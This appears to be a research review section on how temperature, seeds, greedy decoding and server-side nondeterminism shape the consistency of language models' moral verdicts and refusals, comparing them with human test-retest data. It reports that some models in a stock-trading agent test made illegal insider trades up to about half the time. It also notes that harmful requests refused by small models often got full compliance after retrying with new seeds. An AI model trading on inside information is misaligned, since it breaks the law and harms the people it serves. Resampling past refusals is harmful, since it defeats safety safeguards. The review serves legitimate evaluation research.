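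If a model answers "should not" 70% of the time at temperature 1, the odds of that answer are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At 0.4 the power is 2.5, so the odds are 8.3 and the probability is 89%. At 0.1 the power is 10, so the odds are about 4,800 and the probability is 99.98%. The chance that two answers disagree falls from 42% at temperature 1 to 19% at 0.4 and 0.04% at 0.1. "Should not" remains the more probable label at every temperature, because odds above 1 stay above 1 when raised to any positive power.

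| Probability of the usual verdict at temperature 1 | Disagreement at 1 | At 0.7 | At 0.4 | At 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 55% | 50% | 49% | 47% | 21% |
| 70% | 42% | 35% | 19% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.8% | below 0.01% |

Lowering the temperature makes clear verdicts consistent before close ones. At temperature 1, two answers to the same question differ more than 10% of the time if the probability of a given verdict is between 5% and 95%. At temperature 0.1, they differ that often only if the probability at temperature 1 was between 43% and 57%. A low disagreement rate at 0.1 therefore mainly shows that few questions were near a tie.

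The rule also works in reverse. A model that split 95 to 5 between two labels on a Reddit post at temperature 0.4 would split about 76 to 24 at temperature 1. The conversion has to be done separately for each post, because an average over thousands of posts doesn't show how evenly the model split on each one.

The differences in decisiveness that Huang found at a single temperature can arise because training leaves some models with much wider gaps between raw scores than others. For one-token answers, multiplying the temperature by some factor has the same effect as multiplying s, which measures how gradual his fitted curves are, by the same factor. His least decisive model would choose a slightly favoured option 55% of the time at temperature 1 and 89% of the time at 0.1.

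Changing the seed has no such systematic effect. Using five seeds is equivalent to repeating the question five times, and any difference between seeds in the number of "should not" verdicts is due to chance. The same seed can also give different answers at different temperatures. In the earlier four-token example, the random number 0.70 selects "Yes" at temperature 1 but "No" at temperature 0.5, where every number up to 0.869 selects "No".

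### Verdicts that depend on several tokens or labels

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, tested the softmax prediction. They had models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in the role of 100 different characters. Each reply began with a rating from 0 to 5, so a single token gave the answer. For five OpenAI models, they used next-token probabilities to calculate how much the ratings should vary at each temperature. For the smallest models, they also sampled 50 answers per question at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the variation in those answers agreed well with the calculated curves.

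They then compared 15 models at temperature 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the steadiest ratings, with about one thirty-third of the spread of DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. Those three had an average standard deviation of about 0.3 points, which is surprisingly large for such a low temperature. If a model chose between only two neighbouring ratings and every question was equally close, this spread would imply a split of about 55 to 45 on every question at temperature 1. This calculation may not apply to Grok 4, which reasons before it answers, so its rating doesn't depend on one token. Some services may also apply the temperature setting differently.

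Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of single labels, but it can change the ranking of verdicts if several labels count as the same verdict. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model blames the narrator of a Reddit post 40% of the time, the other party 35% and no one 25%. The last two labels both clear the narrator, so the model clears the narrator 60% of the time. At temperature 0.1, it blames the narrator 79% of the time.

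Something similar can happen when a model reasons before it answers. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature token by token is not the same as favouring the most probable complete replies, although they say people commonly assume it is. A low temperature favours the next token with the highest total probability, even if that total is spread over many continuations that are each fairly improbable.

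For example, suppose a model begins its reasoning from duty 40% of the time and from consequences 60% of the time, depending on one token. Reasoning from duty always ends in "should not", while reasoning from consequences ends in "should" 60% of the time, depending on another token.

| Temperature | Starts from consequences | Then concludes "should" | "Should" overall | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
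| 1 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 7% |

At temperature 1 the model's usual verdict is "should not", but at 0.1 its verdict is almost always "should". As the temperature is lowered, disagreement between samples rises slightly before it falls. The odds rule is therefore reliable for a verdict given in the first token, but for a verdict that follows reasoning, lowering the temperature can change the answer as well as make it more consistent.

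### An insider-trading decision at eleven temperatures

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, report one of the largest measured effects of temperature. They tested seven models on a published scenario in which a model acts as a stock-trading agent and can trade illegally on inside information. They sampled 300 replies at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and counted how often each model made the illegal trade. Six of the models fall into three patterns.

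| Model | Violation rate | Two-answer disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at temperature 0, peaking at 53.3% at 0.6 | 10%, rising to 50% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at 0, about 30% from 0.7 upwards | 3%, rising to 42% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59–76% throughout, falling slightly as temperature rises | 36–48% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | indistinguishable from 0% throughout | about 0% |

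Changing the temperature moved DeepSeek's violation rate by up to 48 percentage points. That is about fifteen times the standard error of the difference, so chance can't explain it. But the figure is extreme because it compares the lowest and highest of eleven settings for the most affected model.

The odds rule explains only part of the pattern. It predicts that the less probable option becomes more frequent as the temperature rises, as happened with DeepSeek and Qwen. But it also predicts that DeepSeek's rate would keep rising towards 50%, and the rate instead peaked at temperature 0.6 and then fell. Mistral's rate changed far too little for the rule to explain. Under the rule, a one-token verdict with a probability of 59% at temperature 1 would have a probability of 97% at 0.1, but Mistral's rate never exceeded 76%. The agents wrote a whole turn of text, so many different tokens could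 have affected the decision.

Libert and colleagues also repeated runs of 300 replies six times at a fixed temperature, and the violation rates differed by 3–10 points. They call this a noise floor and point out that lowering the temperature did not reduce it. However, ordinary sampling error would produce a spread of about that size. The standard error of a rate p estimated from n replies is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

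With 300 replies, the standard error is 2.9 points at a rate of 50% and 1.7 points at a rate of 10%. The gap between the highest and lowest of six such estimates averages 2.53 standard errors, which is 7.3 points at a rate of 50% and 4.4 points at 10%. At 50%, the gap would exceed 12 points about one time in twenty. A gap of 3–10 points is therefore roughly what to expect if the model's verdict probability is fixed.

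The spread between runs mainly reflects how precisely a rate can be estimated from 300 replies. With 3,000 replies per run, the spread would shrink to about 1–2 points, but the model would be no more likely to repeat its decision. The violation rates are better evidence that temperature zero did not make the decisions repeatable. If greedy decoding had produced the same reply every time, each rate at temperature zero would have been exactly 0% or 100%. DeepSeek's was 5.3%, and Mistral's was somewhere between 59% and 76%.

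The main study gave nine models, most of them newer, three other decisions at temperature 0.7. The models had to decide whether an agent should stop a chemical leak against its instructions, whether it should recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and whether it should tell a customer about a company's data policy instead of only linking to it. Each model answered 100 times under each of 25 combinations of wording and stakes. The researchers score "decisiveness" as 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals one minus twice the two-answer disagreement, and average it over the levels of stakes.

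On the data-policy decision, six of the nine models scored below 0.20, so two replies from the same model would differ more than 40% of the time. The score pools five wordings, and some of the disagreement arises because models favoured different options depending on the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, told the customer nearly every time. These scores all depend on the temperature, and the researchers acknowledge that the same model can look more or less competent under another setting.

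### Refusals across five seeds

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

Deciding whether to refuse a request, which developers train models to do, differs from giving a moral verdict on what someone should do in a dilemma. But the study shows how much the seed matters at each temperature when everything else stays the same.

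| Model | Requests whose label changed, temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Disagreement at 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 2.5% | 6.4% | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 5.7% | 8.7% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 9.9% | 11.4% |

The disagreement columns are calculated from F, the share of requests whose label changed, and m, the mean modal share. If five labels split four to one, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, and if they split three to two, 6 of the 10 do. The average disagreement between two answers is therefore 0.2F + (1 − m). For Llama at temperature 1, this is 0.2 × 0.236 + 0.074, or 12.1%. The formula gives a slightly low result for requests whose labels split three-one-one.

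Temperature had a weaker effect here than the odds rule predicts. For a verdict given 70% of the time, the rule predicts that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 would cut disagreement by about three quarters. In these models, disagreement fell by 5% to 47%. Two likely reasons are that a label depends on the whole reply and that the judging model makes errors at every temperature.

Larsen measured some of those errors by checking requests to which a model gave five identical replies at temperature zero, so that any difference in labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature zero came from the judge. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to the two replies in 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 replies. If it was equally unreliable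 on the other replies, its errors could account for most of Qwen 2.5's 4.6% disagreement at temperature zero, but much less of the 11.4% at temperature 1.

As with moral verdicts, the instability was concentrated in borderline cases. In a separate analysis of Llama with a different judge, pooled over all temperatures, the mean modal share was 57% for requests involving copyrighted material and 99% for requests about self-harm. Someone with a harmful request can also try again with a new seed. Among model–request pairs that produced full compliance at least once, the median expected number of attempts before full compliance was two.

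### Average scores that barely change

Other researchers find that temperature has little effect. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, compared temperature 0 with vendors' recommended settings and found no significant difference in any of 11 models' scores. *EMNLP* (2025), which profiled 14 models in the role of a teacher, found that temperature had only a minor effect on their scores for moral development, apart from some erratic results in its tests of harmful content.

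These findings are compatible with the 48-point effect because a score over many questions can stay the same while individual verdicts change. Under the odds rule, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 raises a verdict's probability from 70% to 89% on one question and lowers it from 30% to 11% on another, so the average stays at 50%. In a single scenario, such as the insider-trading decision, no opposite change offsets the shift.

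In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models for consistency at temperature 0.5. The models rated nine statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale from 1 to 7, reasoning before each rating. Five statements concern helping others impartially, even at a cost to oneself, and four concern harming some people for a greater good. Each model rated each statement ten times under each of six versions of the instructions. The researchers assessed each model's consistency separately for the two groups of statements, and judged 25 of the 30 results consistent.

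That result is weaker evidence about repeated answers than it seems. The researchers chose the cut-off from a histogram of variances, and each variance combined different statements and instructions as well as repeats. A model could rate each statement the same way on every repeat and still fail because it strongly agreed with some statements and strongly disagreed with others.

Their results at temperature zero support this reading. The same five measurements failed, and the standard deviation averaged 1.68 points across all 30, compared with 1.72 at temperature 0.5. Random sampling seems to have added very little to the spread.

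Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested repeats and temperature changes separately in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*. They gave four models 472 moral choices in Chinese, each with two options. They compared choices made at five temperatures and also asked each question three times at a setting of 0.9 or 0.95.

| Model | Same choice at temperatures 0 and 1 | All three repeats the same | Two-answer disagreement |
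|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 79% | 56% | 29% |
| Ernie-Bot-turbo | 97% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini Pro | 92% | 89% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 94% | 89% | 7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that temperature did not greatly affect the choices. ChatGLM's answers at temperature 1 differed from its answer at temperature 0 21% of the time. If the temperature-0 answer is usually the model's most frequent one, two answers at temperature 1 should disagree with each other between 21% and 33% of the time, and in the repeated runs they disagreed 29% of the time. Most of the apparent effect of raising the temperature from 0 to 1 may therefore be variation that already exists at temperature 1.

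The models also rated how firm each choice was, from 1 to 3, but these ratings were a poor guide to whether a model would repeat its choice. Ernie repeated its choices most reliably, yet it rated 97% of them 2. Gemini rated 89% of its choices 3 but changed its choices more often than Ernie did.

### Models with a fixed temperature

Researchers can't vary the temperature of every recent model. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer sets a temperature other than the default. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, posted example code for GPT-5 mini and an error message saying that the model supports only a temperature of 1. If GPT-5 has the same restriction, its flat line in the insider-trading test may come from eleven runs at the same temperature. Its near-zero violation rate would still stand, but the test wouldn't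 show whether temperature affects that rate.

Madur had to mix temperature settings for a similar reason, using zero for the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models but the default for Claude and GPT-5.5. Differences in consistency between those models may therefore partly reflect their settings.

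## Whether greedy decoding removes instability or hides it

Greedy decoding often fails to make a model's verdicts perfectly repeatable, even though it uses no random numbers. Libert and colleagues found this in the insider-trading test.

Repeated verdicts can differ because the decoder draws tokens at random or because of numerical nondeterminism. Either can change a verdict more easily when the verdict is close. Greedy decoding eliminates only the random draws, so rounding and server load can still change the reply. Even if the model returns the same verdict every time, that verdict is still a close call if its probability is 51%, against 49% for the alternative.

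### How identical requests produce different replies

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

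The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time. But Queens is part of New York City, so a researcher who sorted the replies by city of birth would have found no disagreement where they first diverged.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

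A computer that always added numbers in the same order would always get the same total, so rounding alone would not make replies vary. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that a graphics processor's cores can finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the operations that generate a reply rarely depend on which core finishes first. If the server processes the same group of requests twice, it gets exactly the same numbers.

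To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. If someone sends the same dilemma twice, the batch size will probably differ, so the model's raw scores may differ slightly too.

Such a small change affects a greedy reply only if two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that reasons before answering. In one run, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run with different hardware settings, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead and the replies diverged.

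The gap between the two words' raw scores had shrunk from 0.125 to almost zero. That is a tiny change in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run models, because it can only store numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125.

The softmax formula explains why only near-ties are vulnerable. With two possible tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of either one by about

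$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions 50 times alongside varying numbers of other requests. The raw scores varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 10% and 90%. A change of 0.125 in the raw score, for example, moves a probability of 50% by about three percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about a tenth of a point.

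### How close a tie has to be

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that changing the batch size changed the next token for 0.3–1.3% of tokens across five open models. In four of the models, the original token and its replacement were always among the top three candidates.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same text through a small model twice by itself, as a control, and once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed on all 32,640 tokens, while batching changed 62 of them. In all 62 cases, the top two raw scores were less than 0.05 apart. If no other token had a serious chance, the top two tokens' probabilities were closer than about 51% to 49%.

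That test used float16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bfloat16. Rounding errors were eight times as large in bfloat16, and in a separate comparison on one processor, bfloat16 changed about seven times as many tokens as float16. When a bfloat16 model answered school mathematics questions, half of the changes occurred at gaps of 0.125 or less, where 0.125 is equivalent to a split of 53 to 47. The largest gap at which a change occurred was 0.5, or 62 to 38.

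Repeating a greedy run is a very weak test of whether a verdict was close. Suppose a model gives its verdict in one token and favours "should not" by 70% to 30%. Rounding differences between runs would almost never reverse that, so a thousand greedy runs would probably all return "should not". At temperature 1, two answers from the same model would differ 42% of the time.

Longer replies are more exposed because every token is another chance for a change. If a fraction f of tokens change and every token is equally vulnerable, the chance of at least one change in a reply of n tokens is

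$$1-(1-f)^n$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Chu and colleagues tested, f was 0.48% on mathematics problems. That gives a 38% chance of at least one changed token in a reply of 100 tokens and a 76% chance in a reply of 300. Most changes will be harmless word swaps, but in a model that reasons before it answers, an early change can lead to a different argument and conclusion.

Yuan and colleagues measured this effect by running models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. The standard deviation was about 2 points for two models that don't write out long reasoning. The variation disappeared almost completely when the models ran in a 32-bit number format.

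### Different text and different answers

The text of a greedy reply usually changes much more often than its answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) compared greedy replies to school mathematics questions with and without prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier computations when prompts start with the same text. Caching changed the text of 34–47% of replies, depending on the model. Only 1.1–2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and by the study's averages another 1.1–2.9% went from wrong to right. In total, correctness changed on about 2–5% of questions.

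These rates depend on details a researcher might never notice. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with texts of 512 tokens, batching did not affect the scores at any batch size they tested. At 384 tokens, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions for batches of 8 and 16, but at none for batches of 32. A researcher could therefore find perfect repeatability just because of the prompt's length.

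The closest equivalent for moral verdicts is Madur's three-run check, in which 0 to 7 of 100 binary verdicts changed between runs. That range covers ten configurations, because each of the five models answered with reasoning mode on and with it off or at its minimum. The scenarios included trolley problems, questions about loyalty and authority, and current issues such as predictive policing.

Only the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen runs used greedy decoding. Anthropic's interface did not allow temperature zero with extended thinking, and the OpenAI interface that Madur used had a non-zero default. The range of 0 to 7 therefore reflects both random sampling and numerical nondeterminism. Madur reports modest variation even at temperature zero, as Larsen did for refusals.

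The explanations varied more than the verdicts. Madur asked each model to name the ethical framework behind its answer, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties), and that label changed between runs on 4 to 22 scenarios. Verma found the same pattern in mathematics answers, where the wording was less stable than the conclusion.

Easy scenarios probably keep the rates at which verdicts change between repeated answers low. With reasoning off or at its minimum, all five models had the same most common verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. If the seven scenarios with unstable verdicts in the least consistent configuration were all among the other 21, two answers to the same harder scenario would differ 22% of the time on average.

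### When the greedy verdict is not the usual one

When a model reasons before giving its verdict, lowering the temperature can change the verdict, so greedy decoding may consistently return a verdict that only a minority of sampled answers give. Suppose such a model has to judge whether pushing the man off the footbridge is "wrong" or "permissible", and its first token commits it to one of three lines of reasoning.

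| Line of reasoning | Chance of starting with it | Chance that it then ends in "permissible" | Answers that say "permissible" | Answers that say "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing uses the man as a means | 40% | 10% | 4% | 36% |
| Five deaths are worse than one | 35% | 90% | 31.5% | 3.5% |
| Doing nothing is also a choice | 25% | 98% | 24.5% | 0.5% |
| All answers | 100% | | 60% | 40% |

At temperature 1, 60% of sampled answers will be "permissible". Greedy decoding starts with the argument about using the man as a means, because that argument is the most probable of the three, at 40%. It then takes the more probable ending, "wrong", and would return that verdict every time on a server without numerical nondeterminism. The greedy verdict differs from the most common sampled verdict because two lines of reasoning lead to "permissible" and split its probability between them.

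The probability of the final token would not reveal the problem. Once the model has argued that pushing uses the man as a means, it gives "wrong" a probability of 90%, but that figure applies only given that argument. Averaged over all the arguments the model might generate, the probability of "wrong" is 40%.

The example also shows how rounding can reverse a verdict. The top two first tokens have probabilities of 40% and 35%, which correspond to a gap of 0.13 in raw scores, about as large as the gap that closed between "know" and "have". On a busy server, the model might occasionally start with the five deaths instead and conclude "permissible". But a near-tie between first tokens would not affect the verdict if all three arguments led to the same one.

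Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, found cases where a single token changed the outcome, though in factual and reasoning tasks, not moral dilemmas. They generated one reply from GPT-3.5. At each token of that reply, they sampled many completions from each of the other tokens the model might plausibly have chosen. They then worked out how likely each final answer was at every point in the reply.

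In one example, a question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer for most of the first 34 tokens of the greedy reply. At token 34, the probability shifted abruptly to Mia Sara, and the model ended with that wrong answer. Someone who read only the finished reply could not tell that the correct answer had been more likely earlier.

The token that decides the answer may look trivial. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three school mathematics problems on which a small Llama model's greedy solution left out part of the question after a comma, a full stop or the word "The". When the researchers adjusted the model to rely less on generally common tokens, a token it had originally ranked second or third came first, and the solution was correct. The three problems were hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens.

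There is no good estimate for moral verdicts either, but DeepSeek's decisions in the insider-trading test suggest that the effect can be large. Reporting only the greedy result would make the model look almost certain to obey the law, although it broke the law about half the time at temperature 0.6.

### The case for a fixed answer

Some engineers see numerical nondeterminism simply as a fault to fix. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote its kernels, the small programs that run each operation on the graphics processor, to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

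The fix slows generation, but the delay is manageable. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. Chu and colleagues reduce the extra work by rechecking only tokens whose top two scores are close. This made replies fully repeatable while rechecking 15–19% of tokens in two ordinary models, though a reasoning model needed about half of its tokens rechecked.

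Thinking Machines Lab rejects the view that a little more randomness doesn't matter in systems that are already probabilistic. Unexplained differences can hide real errors and make experiments harder to reproduce. They can also disrupt reinforcement learning, because the software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains the model on them may compute slightly different probabilities. In the lab's test, scores collapsed partway through training unless the lab corrected for the mismatch or eliminated it.

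Greedy verdicts also matter in practice, because they are the only ones users see if an advice service runs its model at temperature zero. Anyone checking such a service should therefore test those verdicts. Two people who submit the same case should also get the same advice, and someone who disputes a verdict should be able to reproduce it. Numerical nondeterminism undermines both, because the verdict can then depend on how many other people are using the server, which is irrelevant to the dilemma.

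### The case against relying on one answer

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that identical output should not be the default goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and a single reply can't show how those probabilities are spread. A verdict of "wrong" from greedy decoding looks the same whether the model would say "wrong" in 51% of samples or in 99%.

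The researchers report that greedy decoding can make models look safer and more dependable than they are. Some models seemed perfectly reliable when given one standard version of a prompt, but failed substantially more often when the researchers reworded or reordered it. Single greedy runs also missed rare dangerous replies that appeared when the researchers took many samples under varied conditions. They would rather see the frequencies of different answers stay the same across runs and hardware, and the meaning of an answer stay the same even if its wording varies.

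Most of this is a good reason not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but a much weaker reason to avoid batch-invariant kernels, because researchers can still sample with deterministic software. A researcher can ask the footbridge question at temperature 1 with a hundred different seeds, and anyone who reuses those seeds on a batch-invariant server will get the same hundred verdicts. Numerical noise would add no useful information to the sample, and Yuan and colleagues warn that it can make a model look more uncertain than it is.

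Training a model to avoid near-ties would be more troubling, because it changes the probabilities themselves. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a small model to widen the gap between its top two tokens, regardless of which one was ahead. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced batch-induced token changes by 35%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell by 2.9 percentage points. The same training on moral questions could push a 52–48 verdict further towards whichever answer was leading. The close call would then be hard to detect even by sampling, because the model would have become more decisive.

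If a service always decodes greedily, the fixed answer is what matters for an exact question. But that answer is weak evidence of how settled the verdict is, and users rarely phrase a question exactly as the researcher did.

### Identical questions and paraphrases

In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) studied how consistently 11 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answered moral questions. To test the effect of temperature, they took 500 questions and asked each one at several temperatures, five times in the same words and separately in five paraphrases.

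Bonagiri and colleagues found that raising the temperature made answers less consistent when the wording stayed the same, but made almost no difference when the wording varied. They conclude that lowering the temperature does not fix moral inconsistency in ordinary use, where people phrase the same question in many ways.

An example shows how both results can arise. Suppose a model's verdict is "wrong" 70% of the time for half the possible wordings of a dilemma and 30% of the time for the other half.

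| Comparison | Disagreement at temperature 1 | Disagreement with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers to the same wording | 42% | 0% |
| Two answers to wordings picked at random | 50% | 50% |

Greedy decoding makes the model say "wrong" every time for half of the wordings and never for the other half. Verdicts now vary between wordings instead of at random, so two people who use the same words always get the same verdict, but two people who choose their words independently are as likely to get different verdicts as they were under sampling.

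If the model instead answered "wrong" 70% of the time for every wording, greedy decoding would reduce both rates to zero. But the rate for paraphrases stayed flat, which suggests that the wordings shifted the models' verdicts in different directions on at least some questions.

It is only indirect evidence about verdicts, however. Another language model writes a "rule of thumb" for each answer, such as a general principle about honesty, and the SaGE score reflects how similar those rules are, not how often a model switches from "wrong" to "permissible". Two answers with the same verdict can receive a low score if they appeal to different principles. A language model also wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the question slightly, although the researchers filtered them for quality.

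Newer models may be less sensitive to paraphrasing. Each of Madur's ten configurations gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten paraphrased scenarios. But with only ten pairs, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points, and many of the scenarios may have been easy. The result is encouraging for ordinary cases but provides little evidence about close calls.

### How to detect a close call

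If a model gives its verdict in the first token and the service discloses token probabilities, one greedy run can be enough to show the split between verdicts. A researcher can add up the probabilities of the labels for each verdict and see whether the split was 52 to 48 or 99 to 1. Fu and colleagues suggest that token probabilities from a single run could also show how vulnerable a reply is to numerical nondeterminism.

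Chu and colleagues' measurements support this. At tokens that changed with the batch size, an average of 2.3 to 3.0 candidates, including the top one, had raw scores within one point of the top score. At other tokens, the average was 1.1 to 1.3.

If a model reasons before giving its verdict, the researcher has to examine the whole reply, since the final token may look certain only because of the argument before it. A near-tie between tokens earlier in the reply may mean the verdict is unstable, but many near-ties are between synonyms. Bigelow and colleagues find out which ones matter by sampling new endings from each alternative token. This can take a lot of computation. If 50 tokens in a reply each had one plausible alternative, sampling 30 endings for each alternative would require 1,500 extra completions.

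Sampling complete answers at temperature 1 is simpler and works even if the service hides its token probabilities. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, whereas a lower temperature would sharpen them and hide many close calls. Ten samples are enough to expose most of them. In the footbridge example, where 60% of answers are "permissible", the chance that ten samples all agree is only 0.6%. The researcher would probably also find that "permissible" was the more common verdict, contrary to the greedy answer. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend reporting averages and error bars over repeated samples when computing resources allow. For a single greedy run, they recommend a 32-bit format.

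If a service offers only greedy answers and no probabilities, the researcher can make trivial edits to the wording to see how close a verdict is, such as changing a name or adding a remark about the weather. Each edit will move the raw scores a little, so a close verdict will flip more easily than a secure one. Suppose, for example, that the verdict depends on one token and that trivial edits shift the gap between the two scores by random amounts, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5.

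| Split at temperature 1 | Gap in raw scores | Chance that ten samples at temperature 1 include both verdicts | Trivial edits that flip the greedy verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 0.08 | 99.8% | 44% |
| 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 99.4% | 21% |
| 70 to 30 | 0.85 | 97% | 5% |
| 90 to 10 | 2.20 | 65% | below 0.01% |

Under these assumptions, twenty trivial edits would almost certainly reveal a 52–48 split but would often miss a 70–30 one. Sampling is more sensitive, so rewording is a poor substitute where sampling is available. But the two methods should often identify the same unstable questions, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that entropy across repeated runs predicted which verdicts would flip after an edit.

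Rewording is still worthwhile after sampling, because a verdict that looks settled in one wording can reverse in another. In the main study by Libert and colleagues, eight of the nine models had at least one decision on which the rate of a given verdict differed by more than 50 percentage points between paraphrases that kept every morally relevant fact. The largest difference was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A researcher who sampled only one of those paraphrases a hundred times could have found almost unanimous answers and missed the reversal.

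## Human and model consistency compared

On the common scale of two-answer disagreement, most of the model figures are lower than the human ones.

| Respondents and questions | Items | Verdict categories | Gap between answers | Temperature | Options reshuffled | Two-answer disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, sacrificial dilemmas (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | 6 | 2, leaving out moves to or from the midpoint | 6–8 days | – | No | 14% |
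| People, controversial kidney pairs (Boerstler and colleagues) | 3 | 2 | Minutes to nearly two weeks | – | Yes | 18–21% |
| People, uncontroversial kidney pairs (same study) | 3 | 2 | Minutes to nearly two weeks | – | Yes | 1–2% |
| GPT-4.1, Reddit conflicts (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | 2,939 | 5 | None needed | 0.4 | No | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same posts | 2,939 | 5 | None needed | 0.4 | No | 4.1% |
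| Qwen2.5-72B, same posts | 2,939 | 5 | None needed | 0.4 | No | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3, same posts | 2,939 | 5 | None needed | 0.4 | No | 8.9% |
| Five newer models, moral scenarios (Madur) | 100 | 2 | None needed | 0 or the provider's default | No | 0–5% |

The studies in the table differ too much to show that models change their verdicts less often than people do. The reported rates for models are less than half those for people, except when people answered easy questions. But the models may have had easier questions, most of them ran at a low temperature, and only the people choosing between kidney patients saw the options change places.

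### Why the lower model figures prove little

The average in the kidney study depended heavily on the choice of questions. It was 11% over all six repeated pairs only because the researchers picked three hard pairs and three easy ones. If nine out of ten pairs had been easy, the average would have been 3–4%, about the same as for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Reddit posts. Nobody knows what share of those posts are close calls, though it may well be small.

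Madur's scenarios allow a slightly fairer comparison, because 21 of them divided the models. On those 21, with reasoning off or at its minimum, two different models gave opposite verdicts 46% of the time. Two different people did so 40–50% of the time on the controversial kidney pairs. The most consistent of the ten model configurations never changed a verdict on the 21 scenarios, but two answers from the least consistent could differ up to 22% of the time, compared with 18–21% for people. Some models may therefore be no steadier than people on questions that divide respondents about equally.

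The footbridge dilemma is one of the few items with consistency figures for both people and models. In Rehren's data, 11% of participants reversed their verdict on it after a week. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, two answers from the same reasoning model would differ 41–50% of the time, while the models that answered without reasoning never gave the utilitarian verdict. The two studies used different wording and categories, so the exact gap means little, but on this dilemma some models were much less consistent than people and others were much more consistent.

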